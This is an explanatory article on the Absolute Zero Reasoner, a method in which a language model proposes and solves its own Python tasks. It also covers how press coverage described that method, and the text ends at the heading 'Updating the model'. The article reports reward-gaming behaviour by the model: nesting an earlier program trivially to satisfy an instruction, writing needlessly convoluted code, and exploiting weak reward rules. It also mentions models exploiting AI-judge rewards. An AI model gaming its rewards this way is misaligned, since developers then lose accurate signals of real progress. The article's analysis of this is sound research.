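# The Absolute Zero Reasoner and the prospect of training AI without human data

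## How language models learn from human work

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model to reason. The model writes short programming puzzles, tries to solve them, and learns from the results of running the code. Zhao, Wu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Pennsylvania State University described the method in *Absolute Zero*, which they posted on arXiv in May 2025 and published at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. AZR applies a broader idea, which the team named Absolute Zero, of training a model only on tasks it sets itself, with an environment that checks the answers.

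Language models ordinarily learn from material that people have written or selected, and they learn from it in different ways at different stages of training. The method is interesting because it leaves out some of this material. One multiplication problem, 17 × 24, can show what people contribute at each stage.

### Pretraining and the base model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody marks anything right or wrong. If the text includes a times table, or a teacher's page on splitting 24 into 20 and 4 before multiplying, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the same steps. People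 wrote the text, most of them with no thought of training a machine.

Few companies publish what goes into this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how the institute trained a family of open models. It pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from web crawls and academic PDFs. A second phase, called midtraining, added 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these two phases and a short phase on long documents took about 47 of the 56 days of training, and the remaining training took about nine.

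The result is a base model, which is the starting point for all further training but not yet a chatbot. Given "What is 17 × 24?", it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as on a worksheet, because such text often continues that way. By this point, though, the base model has usually been trained on a lot of written reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so "raw text" and "teaching material" are less distinct than the names suggest.

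### Worked solutions and checked answers

Developers call the later stages of training "post-training". The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to these stages, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Each example contains a question, the working ("17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and together they make 408") and the answer. Training raises the probability that the model, given the question, produces that working and answer. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, the working may come from human experts or from a stronger AI model, and the second source is now common. Models wrote some of the worked solutions for Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example. Many recipes follow SFT with preference tuning, in which the model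 learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires less human work. The developer supplies the question and the final answer, 408, but not the working. The model writes its own working, a program compares its final answer with 408, and the model gets a reward if they match. For a coding problem, the developer supplies test cases, and the program runs the model's code against them.

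Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3* and used it as the last stage of training, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning. Their training problems came from existing collections: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics problems) and instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. In their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3 and the GSM8K score, which had little room to rise, from 94.2 to 95.5.

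### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the zero setting

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, with a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that training could skip the worked solutions altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT first. This is called the zero setting. The researchers suspected that human solutions limit a model, because people tend to write up a clean argument and leave out the false starts and the checking, which may be the habits a model needs to learn.

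The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is simple at its core. For each question the model produces a group of attempts, 16 in this case, and a program gives each one a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for every attempt:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408, and we count only the reward for correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Problems are useful only while the model solves them some of the time,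 so any system that writes its own problems has to aim for that level of difficulty.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking the most common answer out of 16 raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's responses also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, often at the word "wait", although nobody had given it examples of that during the reinforcement learning.

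People were still all over the process, however. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), itemises the questions: 26,000 in mathematics from exams and competitions, 17,000 algorithm problems of the kind found on contest websites, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic problems. Each came with a reference answer or a set of tests. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them, so the choice of checker shaped the choice of subject. Some of the logic problems were synthetic, but even there part of the set consisted of human contest problems that a pipeline had converted into puzzles about a program's inputs and outputs. (AZR's own puzzles have much the same form.)

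DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, was hard to read, and did poorly at tasks like writing. For DeepSeek-R1, the released model, the company therefore brought back some human data by training on thousands of worked examples before the reinforcement learning. Annotators rewrote some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked the results. The examples included even simple sums, and the prompt for generating those contains a full worked solution to "How much is 5+4?"

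The zero setting has since become a standard research tool. Ettinger and colleagues released an "RL-Zero" version of Olmo 3 so others could study how the contents of pretraining affect reinforcement learning. Nobody can study this properly with a model whose pretraining data are secret. In November 2026, *Represented but misread* used that version alongside conventionally trained ones in a comparison of what post-training changes. Most of the open models in that comparison still go through SFT.

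### Learners that invent their own tasks

In the zero setting, people still supply the questions and answers for post-training. The obvious candidate to replace them is self-play, in which a model learns from games or tasks that it, or a copy of it, creates. Self-play has a long history in board games, where programs for checkers, backgammon and Go improved by playing against themselves. The rules of a game define the problem and determine who has won, but a model learning outside a game needs some way to come up with tasks worth attempting.

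Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, worked on this for decades. Schmidhuber (2010) describes a system from 1991 that earned internal reward for expected improvement in its predictions. He developed a two-player version between 1997 and 2002, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2003 publication from this line of work as an origin of their approach. In the two-player version, two modules called the "left brain" and the "right brain" propose small programs to run and bet on the results. If they disagree, the system runs the program and the winner takes the loser's stake. Each module therefore gains by finding experiments whose results the other predicts wrongly. Once both make the same predictions in some area, neither can gain from more bets there, so they have to look elsewhere.

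Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, turned the idea into a search procedure, with children's play as the model. The search looks for a pair consisting of a new task and a modified problem solver, and the pair has to meet three conditions:

- The old solver cannot do the new task.
- The modified solver can.
- The modified solver can still do every earlier task.

The procedure accepts the first pair it can find and validate, then starts again. This favours tasks just beyond what the solver can already do. Schmidhuber warned that a general version, released on a computer network, might come into conflict with human intentions.

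Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, at the French computer science institute Inria, approached the same problem by studying curiosity in infants and robots. According to The Economist, he and others have spent some 20 years building agents with their own internal rewards. The first such agents sought out whatever they predicted badly, so they could get stuck on pure noise, which is always unpredictable. Oudeyer instead rewarded progress, meaning a fall in prediction error, which steers the learner away from both what it has mastered and what it cannot learn. Zhao and his co-author Zilong Zheng named both Schmidhuber and Oudeyer as forerunners when WIRED interviewed them for *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions* (2026).

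The closest of the early designs to AZR is probably the one that Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, presented at a conference in 2018. One agent has two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it: she moves through a maze, say, flips a switch and stops. Bob then has to repeat what she did, or undo it. If Alice takes *t*<sub>A</sub> steps and Bob *t*<sub>B</sub>, then, up to a scaling factor,

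Bob's reward = −*t*<sub>B</sub>

Alice's reward = max(0, *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>)

Bob is rewarded for being quick, and Alice is rewarded when Bob is slower than she was. When Bob fails, Alice earns less the more steps she used. Suppose an episode has a limit of 30 steps, and a failure by Bob counts as using all the steps Alice left him. If she uses 5 steps and he fails, she earns 25 − 5 = 20. If she uses 20 and he fails, she earns max(0, 10 − 20) = 0. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest task Bob cannot yet do, and that task gets harder as Bob improves.

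Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this in a corridor of 25 positions. When Alice moved at random, her tasks helped Bob at first but later held him back because they never took him far. When Alice was trained, she kept lengthening the trips, and Bob eventually did about as well as an agent given a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, practice with Alice let the agent learn its real goal much faster than training on that goal alone. These environments are too simple to support many conclusions about mathematics, but the results do show that a learner can produce a sensible sequence of exercises without a person designing it.

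### What "zero data" counts

Zhao and colleagues combined the two lines of work by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and having the model set its own tasks, as Alice does. They argue that good questions and answers from experts are scarce and expensive, and that if AI ever surpasses people, it may have little left to learn from questions people can think up. Both arguments seem fair when applied to the supply of problems for reinforcement learning. They apply less well to pretraining, where the team acknowledges a similar shortage that AZR does not relieve.

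Unlike its forerunners, AZR begins with a pretrained large language model (LLM). Schmidhuber designed PowerPlay to train a solver from scratch, and Alice began with random moves. AZR's published algorithm lists a "pretrained base LLM" as its first requirement, and the main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

It is hard to say how much of the eventual ability comes from that starting point. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say this training enables the base model to produce plausible attempts at a problem, and reinforcement learning then identifies and strengthens the good ones. A model that had never seen multiplication would be unlikely to produce 408 in 16 tries, so reinforcement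 learning would probably have no correct answer to reward.

The "zero" in Absolute Zero means that people supply no questions, worked solutions or answers after pretraining. AZR's base model had already learned from an enormous body of human writing.

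## What WIRED and other outlets claimed in January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the American technology magazine WIRED introduced AZR to a general audience in *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions*. Zhao and colleagues had posted their paper eight months earlier, so the research was older than "starting" suggests. WIRED summarized the experiment mostly accurately, but mixed that summary with claims about AI in general and about the future, which need quite different evidence.

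### The claims in the article

The article called today's models "copycats". That description is fair for supervised fine-tuning but fits RLVR less well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, relied on people for its questions but had no worked solutions to copy.

WIRED presented AZR as the alternative, a model that learns without human input. According to WIRED, AZR sets itself problems and uses its successes and failures to refine "the original model". That phrase implies that AZR started from an existing model, which the article identified as Qwen, in versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

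"Without human input" is still too strong, and the researchers narrowed their own version of the claim. Zhao and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that AZR learns without "any external data", but in the NeurIPS abstract they ruled out only external "human or distillation data" (distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Even the narrower claim applies only to training after pretraining.

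A more literal version of the claim appeared in September 2026. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Levine (2026) started two models from random numbers instead of pretrained weights. One model writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can in principle run any program, and each program produces a string of bytes. The other model learns to predict the next byte. The first is rewarded for strings at the edge of what the second can predict. Levine then tested the approach on natural data that neither model had seen in training, and prediction errors fell in a regular way as self-play used more computing power. WATTBA's *AI leert voorspellen van zelfbedachte oefeningen, zonder echte data* (2026), a Dutch report on the work, mentions text, music and DNA among the test material and calls it a first trial with small models. Although people designed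 the procedure, the models' weights, unlike AZR's, were not shaped by human writing.

WIRED also reported that AZR beat some models trained on human-curated data. This is weaker than the paper's claim that AZR had the best overall result among comparable models, by 1.8 points on average.

According to the article, the model gets better at posing problems as well as solving them, so its tasks become harder as it improves. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this. Two code metrics they used to track the complexity of the proposed programs rose during training, although neither was part of the reward. However, when the solver had to reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, its version was on average slightly simpler than the proposer's. The researchers concluded that the proposer often makes code look needlessly convoluted. Some of the rise in complexity may therefore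 not reflect harder tasks.

WIRED acknowledged the system's main limit: for now, it works only on problems with easily checked answers, such as mathematics or coding. AZR's training is slightly narrower than that, since all its tasks are Python programs and mathematics comes in only when the researchers test the finished model. The limit was still under discussion in August 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) published *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* ("Outside mathematics and code, can large models still evolve by themselves?"). In those two fields, reference answers and compilers provide accurate rewards that are easy to produce, but creative writing and research analysis usually have no single right answer to compare with.

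WIRED suggested that the method might later extend to agents that browse the web or do office chores, perhaps with the AI model itself judging whether an agent had acted correctly. Zhao and colleagues chose code execution partly because models can learn to exploit a reward that comes from another neural network, and an AI judge would bring that problem back.

The article's boldest claim was about superintelligence. It suggested that a method like this could, in theory, take models beyond human teaching, and Zhao's co-author Zilong Zheng added, "Once we have that it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence." His remark is conditional, and meeting the condition is most of the difficulty. The same ambition appears in the research papers. Zhao and colleagues call their approach a promising step towards superhuman reasoning, and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a related project,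 opens its abstract by describing self-evolving language models as "a scalable path toward super-intelligence". One would expect higher scores on short coding and mathematics problems early on such a path, but also from a useful method that soon levels off.

The article also reported that large labs were taking up the idea, and mentioned Agent0 and Meta's work on self-play for software. Published experiments show interest in the method, but they do not show that any company uses it to train its products.

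### A training run that ends

AZR learns only during a training run, which the paper's settings fix at 500 steps. In each step, the model writes tasks, attempts them and receives an update to its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights do not change after the last step, though "Models that learn by asking themselves questions" could easily be read to mean models that never stop learning.

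Even if the finished model works out the answer to a hard question, its weights do not change, so it has to start again in a new conversation. Improving it takes another training run, which people have to set up and pay for.

A reader on Slashdot, a technology discussion site that carried an extract from the WIRED article, asked whether developers can now update a language model bit by bit, or whether the learning disappears when the context window (the text the model can currently take into account) resets. What AZR learns in training survives a reset because it is stored in the weights, but users' conversations do not change those weights. Another reader pointed out that developers have always been able to fine-tune language models, so a lasting change to the weights is not new in itself. AZR's novelty is the source of its training tasks.

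Some of the confusion comes from a caption in the paper, which describes the loop as one that "can be repeated indefinitely". This is true of the procedure, since nothing in it depends on the number 500, but it does not mean that the model would keep improving.

Axios, an American news site, ran *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) on 27 January, less than three weeks after WIRED's article. The piece does not mention AZR, but it uses "recursive self-improvement" for two different ideas. The first is learning during use. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was looking into models that "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. The second is AI that does the work of developing AI, as in Sam Altman's plan for an automated AI researcher at OpenAI by March 2028.

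Later coverage has mostly kept that term for AI that helps build its successors, as in the Associated Press's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) and NPR's *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?* (Donevan, Detrow and Yu, 2026). Huamani and Ortutay cite Anthropic's statement in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading" Anthropic meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. AZR, by contrast, contributes to its own training only by writing and solving exercises. It does not change its training algorithm or design a new model.

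Work on models that learn during use has also advanced. On 5 December 2026, the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl published *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* ("AI can improve itself. This may change the future of artificial intelligence"), about an open language model that can analyse its own mistakes and modify its parameters without retraining. Readers who thought AZR keeps learning were probably imagining a model more like this one.

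Hassabis's caution in the Axios piece applies to AZR, though he was not talking about it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and in chess a program can easily check whether a planned move is legal. "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game," he said. A Python interpreter is much more like a chess game than like office work, because it gives a definite result for every valid program. The limit WIRED stated comes from the same fact.

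### What other accounts added and left out

The stronger versions of the story began before WIRED's coverage. In July 2025 Tony Siciliani described AZR on the developer site DZone as a way for AI to learn "from scratch". An undated Lebanese article, This is Beirut's *When AI Learns Without Us*, went further, claiming that AZR relies on no human database, "has no boundaries" and does not merely execute but "thinks". The article never mentions Qwen or pretraining. It also gives "solving a complex equation" as an example of a task AZR might set itself, although AZR sets only programming tasks.

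The Italian site AI-Radar's article *Self-Interrogating AI* described the approach in very general terms, as an AI that explores and understands the world by asking its own questions, with possible uses from industrial automation to scientific research. In AZR's case, that world consists of short Python programs and their outputs.

Hills, in *Do AI Models Learn Best by Self-Questioning?*, published on the site Villpress, begins much as WIRED did, with models that "have always learned by copying". Hills then describes models that write their own practice problems and calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). But in ordinary RLVR people supply the problems, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-R1, one of Hills's main examples. Another example is a small Qwen mathematics model whose score rose from 36% to 73.6% after RLVR with a single training problem. This shows how little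 data RLVR can need, but a person still supplied the problem.

The mix-up credits self-set tasks with the successes of ordinary RLVR, which makes them look much better established than they are. Hills is otherwise fairly careful, and says that none of this means AI will suddenly become superintelligent. The article also includes a June 2025 finding that a model improved by 21.4% with random rewards, compared with 29.1% with correct ones. If rewards that contain no information can help that much, a higher score after training does not by itself show that a model learned from its checked answers.

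### Whether self-made data amplifies errors

The most useful argument among the Slashdot readers was about quality. One dismissed the method as "overfitting" that would only amplify GIGO ("garbage in, garbage out"). A model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples that it does badly on anything else. The GIGO concern is that a model trained on its own output will learn its mistakes as if they were correct and repeat them with more confidence.

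Another reader replied that AZR has a clear reward, and that AlphaGo learned winning strategies from millions of games against itself. A third argued, rightly it seems, that the method should work well where the system has a valid test for its results but will probably amplify garbage elsewhere.

Suppose the model writes a program that multiplies its input by 24, and chooses 17 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 408. If the model, now acting as solver, predicts 418, it gets no credit, however plausible its reasoning looks, because its answer doesn't match Python's output. If the model marked its own answers instead, it could accept 418, and training would make that mistake more likely.

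Running the code shows what a program returns, but not whether the program is useful for training, so a model could still fill its training with valid puzzles that teach it very little. AZR relies on its rule for rewarding tasks to prevent this, but that rule measures only how often the solver succeeds.

Zhao and colleagues argue that overfitting is less likely in AZR than with a fixed set of problems, because new tasks keep arriving. Their better evidence is that scores rose on coding and mathematics tests of a different kind from the training tasks. A model that had only memorised its own puzzles would probably not improve on those tests, although the random-reward result is a reason for caution about the cause of the improvement.

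One Slashdot reader objected to the words "asking" and "learning", arguing that both require intent. For AZR, "asking a question" means producing a program and an input in response to a prompt that the researchers wrote, and "learning" means changing the weights so that rewarded outputs become more probable. Anyone can check whether these things happen, and whether they help, without settling whether asking and learning require intent.

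### A test for each claim

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Today's models are "copycats" | Separate the training that rewards imitation from the training that rewards checked results, and look for correct solutions that do not appear in the training data |
| AZR learned without human input | List everything people supplied, including the pretraining text, the prompts, the reward rule and the checker |
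| AZR beat some models that had human-curated data | Compare models with the same starting point, tests and amount of training, and add a run with random rewards |
| Its tasks get harder as it improves | Give early and late tasks to one unchanging solver and compare its success rates |
| It works only where answers are easy to check | Repeat the training on another kind of task with a less reliable checker, and have people verify a sample of the results |
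| The approach could lead past human teaching to superintelligence | See whether the trained model solves problems that its base model cannot solve even in many attempts, and whether the gains continue in longer runs |
| Large labs are taking it up | Look for self-set tasks in companies' own accounts of how they trained the models they released |

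## How the Absolute Zero Reasoner is trained, step by step

Several of these tests depend on which tasks the model writes during a training step, which of them pass the checks, and what earns a reward. In AZR, one model writes tasks as the proposer and answers them as the solver. The checker, a program that runs Python code, determines which tasks are valid and which answers are right. The model then learns from its results in both roles at once.

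### One program, three kinds of task

Zhao and colleagues define a task as a program, an input, and the output Python returns when it runs the program on that input. Leaving out one of the three makes a question, which is to find the missing part. For example, the program below multiplies two whole numbers and adds one if the product is odd.

```python
def f(a, b):
    product = a * b
    if product % 2 == 1:
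        product = product + 1
    return product
```

Given 17 and 24, it returns 408.

In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output without running the code. Here, that means multiplying 17 by 24, recognizing that 408 is even, and stopping there.

In an abduction task, the solver is given the program and the output, 408, and has to find an input that produces it. The pairs 17 and 24, 12 and 34, and 11 and 37 all work, the last because its product is 407 and the program adds one. Since more than one input can be correct, the checker runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts it if the output is 408, without comparing it with the original input. Requiring 17 and 24 would mark correct answers wrong and train the model to guess which numbers the proposer had picked.

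Many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check fit this form. Zhao and colleagues gave one of their trained models a Sudoku as an abduction task: the program blanks out 51 cells of a completed grid, and the model has to recover the grid from the result. It succeeded, though the grid is the same as the long-standing example in Wikipedia's article on Sudoku, so the base model had quite possibly seen the answer. (The program also chooses the cells at random, which AZR's own checks would not allow in a training task.)

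In an induction task, the solver has to write the program. The proposer starts from an existing program and supplies a set of inputs (ten in the published examples) and a short message about what the program does. Python computes the outputs. The solver receives the message and the first five input-output pairs, and the checker then runs the solver's program on all ten inputs.

Suppose the five visible pairs for the program above all have even products. A solver that writes `return a * b` matches every one of them. But if one of the hidden inputs is 3 and 5, its program returns 15 where the original returns 16, and the solver gets no credit. A program that only lists the five visible answers also fails on the hidden pairs.

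| Task | The solver sees | The solver gives | The checker accepts it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program, input | an output | it equals the stored output |
| Abduction | program, output | an input | the program turns it into the stored output |
| Induction | five input-output pairs, message | a program | it gives the stored output for all ten inputs |

The message is necessary because infinitely many programs fit any five input-output pairs, but some messages reveal much more than others. In one example that Zhao and colleagues print, the message describes the whole procedure (sort a list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, add up the results), so the task is close to an ordinary programming exercise. In another, the message is only an instruction to find the rule, and the program replaces each of the numbers 0 to 4 with a different value and adds up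 the replacements. The five visible pairs are just enough to work out all five values, but only if the solver first guesses that the rule has this form.

Zhao and colleagues chose programs because a programming language can express any computation, and because earlier research had found that training on code improves reasoning. They kept all three task types because test scores fell when they removed some. They also tried a fourth type, in which the proposer wrote a faulty program and the solver had to name the error that Python would raise. This task made no noticeable difference to the scores and used more computing power, so they dropped it.

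### Filling the buffers

The procedure starts with a single triplet, whose program is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The base model writes more programs and inputs, at first with this one example in its prompt and later with up to six of its own. Those that pass the checks form a seed set of four times the batch size, or 256 triplets for a batch of 64. The deduction and abduction buffers, which store past tasks, both start with this set. The model then writes inputs and messages for programs from the seed set until the induction buffer holds the same number of tasks. The model's weights stay fixed until all three buffers are filled and training begins.

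The identity function contributes very little. Zhao and colleagues write that the base model could start without it, and that they included it mainly to show the method can take a seed. At this point, the procedure does require a model that already writes working Python.

The researchers also tried a much richer seed, filling the first buffer with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Coding scores rose faster early on but levelled off at roughly the usual level, and mathematics scores ended up lower. They suggest that a model may learn mathematical reasoning better from tasks it wrote itself. That seems a lot to conclude from one comparison, but the coding result suggests that a richer seed improves early scores without raising the final ones much.

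### Proposing new tasks

In each step, the model attempts 64 new tasks of each type. For deduction and abduction, it receives six past triplets, drawn at random from the matching buffer, and is asked to write a program that differs from them and takes several steps of reasoning to follow. For induction, it receives one program from either of those buffers and writes only the inputs and the message.

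The six examples are there for variety. A model given the same prompt every time is likely to keep writing the same few kinds of program, and test scores fell when Zhao and colleagues used a fixed prompt. How the system draws the examples may matter too. When the researchers favoured recent tasks, they saw signs of collapse and went back to drawing from the whole buffer with equal probability. They don't explain the problem, but a model shown mostly its latest tasks can easily end up imitating them.

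A more ambitious design required the proposer to build new programs out of old ones. Half of the time, the prompt contained one to three earlier programs and asked for a new program that used them. Tasks should have become harder automatically, since later programs would contain earlier ones. Instead, the model often wrote an outer program *f* that just returned the result of the inner program *g*, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*). This satisfied the instruction without making the solver's task any harder. The researchers abandoned the design because it brought no significant improvement, although they note that the checker could detect and penalise this shortcut.

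### Deciding which tasks are valid

A proposal must pass three checks before it becomes a task. First, Python runs the program on its input, and the run must finish without an error and return something. The output completes the triplet, so the proposer doesn't have to supply the answer, whereas it would if it wrote word problems.

The next check rejects any program that uses one of 15 banned names, most of them standard Python modules. Some, such as `subprocess`, could let a program interfere with the machine it runs on, although banning names protects only weakly against harmful code. Others, such as `random` and `datetime`, would make the output change from one run to the next.

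The last check is for this kind of change. A stored output can serve as the right answer only if the program is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input. AZR can't run a program infinitely many times, so it runs it twice and compares the outputs. This catches most problems, but a program that returned heads or tails at random would still pass half the time if it got past the list of banned names.

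The code printed in the appendix to *Absolute Zero* makes both runs in the same Python session, so it also misses outputs that change only between sessions. Python's built-in `hash` function, for example, normally gives a word the same value throughout a session but a different value in the next. No solver could predict that value, so a task that depends on it would earn the proposer nothing. The task would still enter the buffer, which accepts every valid task regardless of its reward, and may later be given to the model as an example.

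A task can pass all three checks and still be much simpler than it looks. Zhao and colleagues print one proposed program whose long comments describe it as rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list in a "challenging way". The comments also mention a step involving prime numbers, but according to them the program leaves each element unchanged "for demonstration". The code's output depends only on how many elements the list has, so in an abduction task any list of 20 elements would be a correct answer.

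The researchers tried deleting comments like these, expecting that the solver would have to work harder without them, but performance dropped significantly. Their explanation is that comments carry hints from the proposer to the solver, and that some tasks are impossible without a hint. They also tried deleting global variables, which are values defined outside the function, because these sometimes gave away the answer. For example, a line above the example program that read `numbers = (17, 24)` would spoil it as an abduction task. Performance dropped again, so the researchers keep comments and global variables in the programs that the model writes during training and remove them only from the programs in the seed set.

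Zhao and colleagues offer two reasons for the second drop. The model receives a reward for a program that differs from the one it wrote, which confuses the learning signal, and a solver may still learn something by reasoning toward an answer it can already see. The first reason is easier to believe. Leaked answers probably do limited harm anyway, since the solver tends to get those tasks right every time, and the proposer receives no reward for tasks the solver always gets right.

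### Rewarding the proposer

In the general idea of Absolute Zero, a proposed task should earn a reward according to how much the model would improve by training on it. This is close to Oudeyer's reward for progress. Measuring it directly would mean training on each task separately and testing the model before and after, which is far too expensive, so AZR uses the solve rate as a substitute. The solver attempts each new task eight times, and the checker counts the successes. Then

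proposer's reward = 0, if the solve rate is 0 or 1

proposer's reward = 1 − solve rate, otherwise

| Successes in eight attempts | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Tasks that the model always or never solves earn zero because, as in DeepSeek's training, the model has nothing useful to learn from them.

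Between the two ends, the formula gives its highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most. A rule that favoured the middle could instead multiply the solve rate by 1 minus the solve rate, which peaks at four successes out of eight.

In practice luck makes the rule somewhat more moderate. A very hard task will usually fail all eight times and earn nothing. If *p* is the solver's true chance of success and the attempts are independent, the average reward for a task is

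1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>

where the last term accounts for the cases in which all eight attempts fail. A task with a 1% chance of success earns 0.07 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.50. The maximum, about 0.65, comes at a chance of roughly 26%. So the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four, which is hard but perhaps not far from what the researchers had in mind. The figure depends on the number of attempts. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the best chance of success would be about 6%, so a developer who raised the number just to measure the solve rate more accurately would also be asking for harder tasks.

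The rule does not account for why a solve rate is low. If a program returns only True or False and the solver guesses, it will be right about half the time, and the proposer will earn about 0.5 for a task that required no reasoning. Needless complication can also lower the solve rate. In either case, the proposer would earn a good reward while the solver's results on outside tests did not improve, so the reward alone is a poor measure of progress. *Towards Understanding Self Play*, an independent study of AZR, has since tested a different proposer reward.

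Zhao and colleagues tested additions to the rule. They gave extra reward for complex programs, using standard measures from software engineering, and for variety, measured by how far a program differed from the examples in the prompt or how rare its answer was. Of the four ways they tried to combine these bonuses with the main reward, simple addition gave the most stable runs. The variety bonuses made no significant difference to performance, and the final system uses none of the additions.

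It is unclear how much the proposer's reward contributes. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the proposer without training it, scores fell only moderately. They suspect that learning both roles in one set of weights causes some interference. The two rewards tended to move in opposite directions during training, as expected, since the proposer earns more for tasks the solver often gets wrong. Under the rule for impossible tasks, the proposer earns nothing when the solver fails every time, so the two roles are not purely in competition.

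### Rewarding the solver and penalising bad format

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and these are the values that go into the solve rate. For the update itself, AZR replaces the 0 with a penalty:

| The solver's response | Reward used in the update |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | −0.5 |
| Incorrect format | −1 |

The model must use the format from DeepSeek-R1, which puts the reasoning and the final answer in separate labelled parts so that the checker can find the answer. For the proposer, the format also includes the validity checks, so a program that crashes counts as badly formatted. A valid task earns the proposer a reward between 0 and 0.875.

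The checker scores only the final answer, even when the reasoning is bad. In the sort-and-multiply task, the model miscalculates the first example and writes that the outputs it was given may contain an error. At the end it lists "corrected" outputs, including 13 for a list that gives 17. The program it submits is still correct, so it earns the full reward under AZR's rules. Much the same is true of ordinary RLVR. If the update raises the probability of the whole response, it reinforces the mistaken arithmetic as well as the correct program. Only later tasks in which the same habit leads to a wrong answer can correct it.

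Penalties for bad format help at the start, when a base model often produces output the checker can't read. But they can also dominate the training, as a small reproduction showed. Wingard's *Reproducing Absolute Zero* describes this project, which a team of three did in about five days at the end of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. To save time, they used a model with 3 billion parameters and replaced general Python programs with one family of arithmetic problems, finding inverses modulo a prime number. They set the difficulty by limiting the size of the prime, and began with problems the model could solve about 25% of the time.

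For most of the run, the proposer failed to format its tasks correctly. Its reward stayed negative until about step 180 of 200, then rose only to about zero, which means its tasks were readable but too easy or too hard to earn anything. Whenever a proposal was unreadable, the system gave the solver a problem the team had generated in advance. The model's accuracy on a separate set of problems still rose by about 10 percentage points over the run, but little of the gain in the first 180 steps can have come from tasks the model invented. Accuracy then dropped just as the proposer got the format right. Wingard suspects that learning the proposal format somehow hurt the model's solving, and that a longer run might have fixed this.

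The full AZR has a similar fallback. If a batch contains fewer than 64 valid new tasks of some type, the system tops it up with old ones from the buffer. This keeps training stable when the proposer produces too few valid tasks in a step, but it also means that training could continue even if the proposer stopped working. The share of valid new tasks in each batch is therefore worth tracking alongside the solver's accuracy.

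### Updating the model

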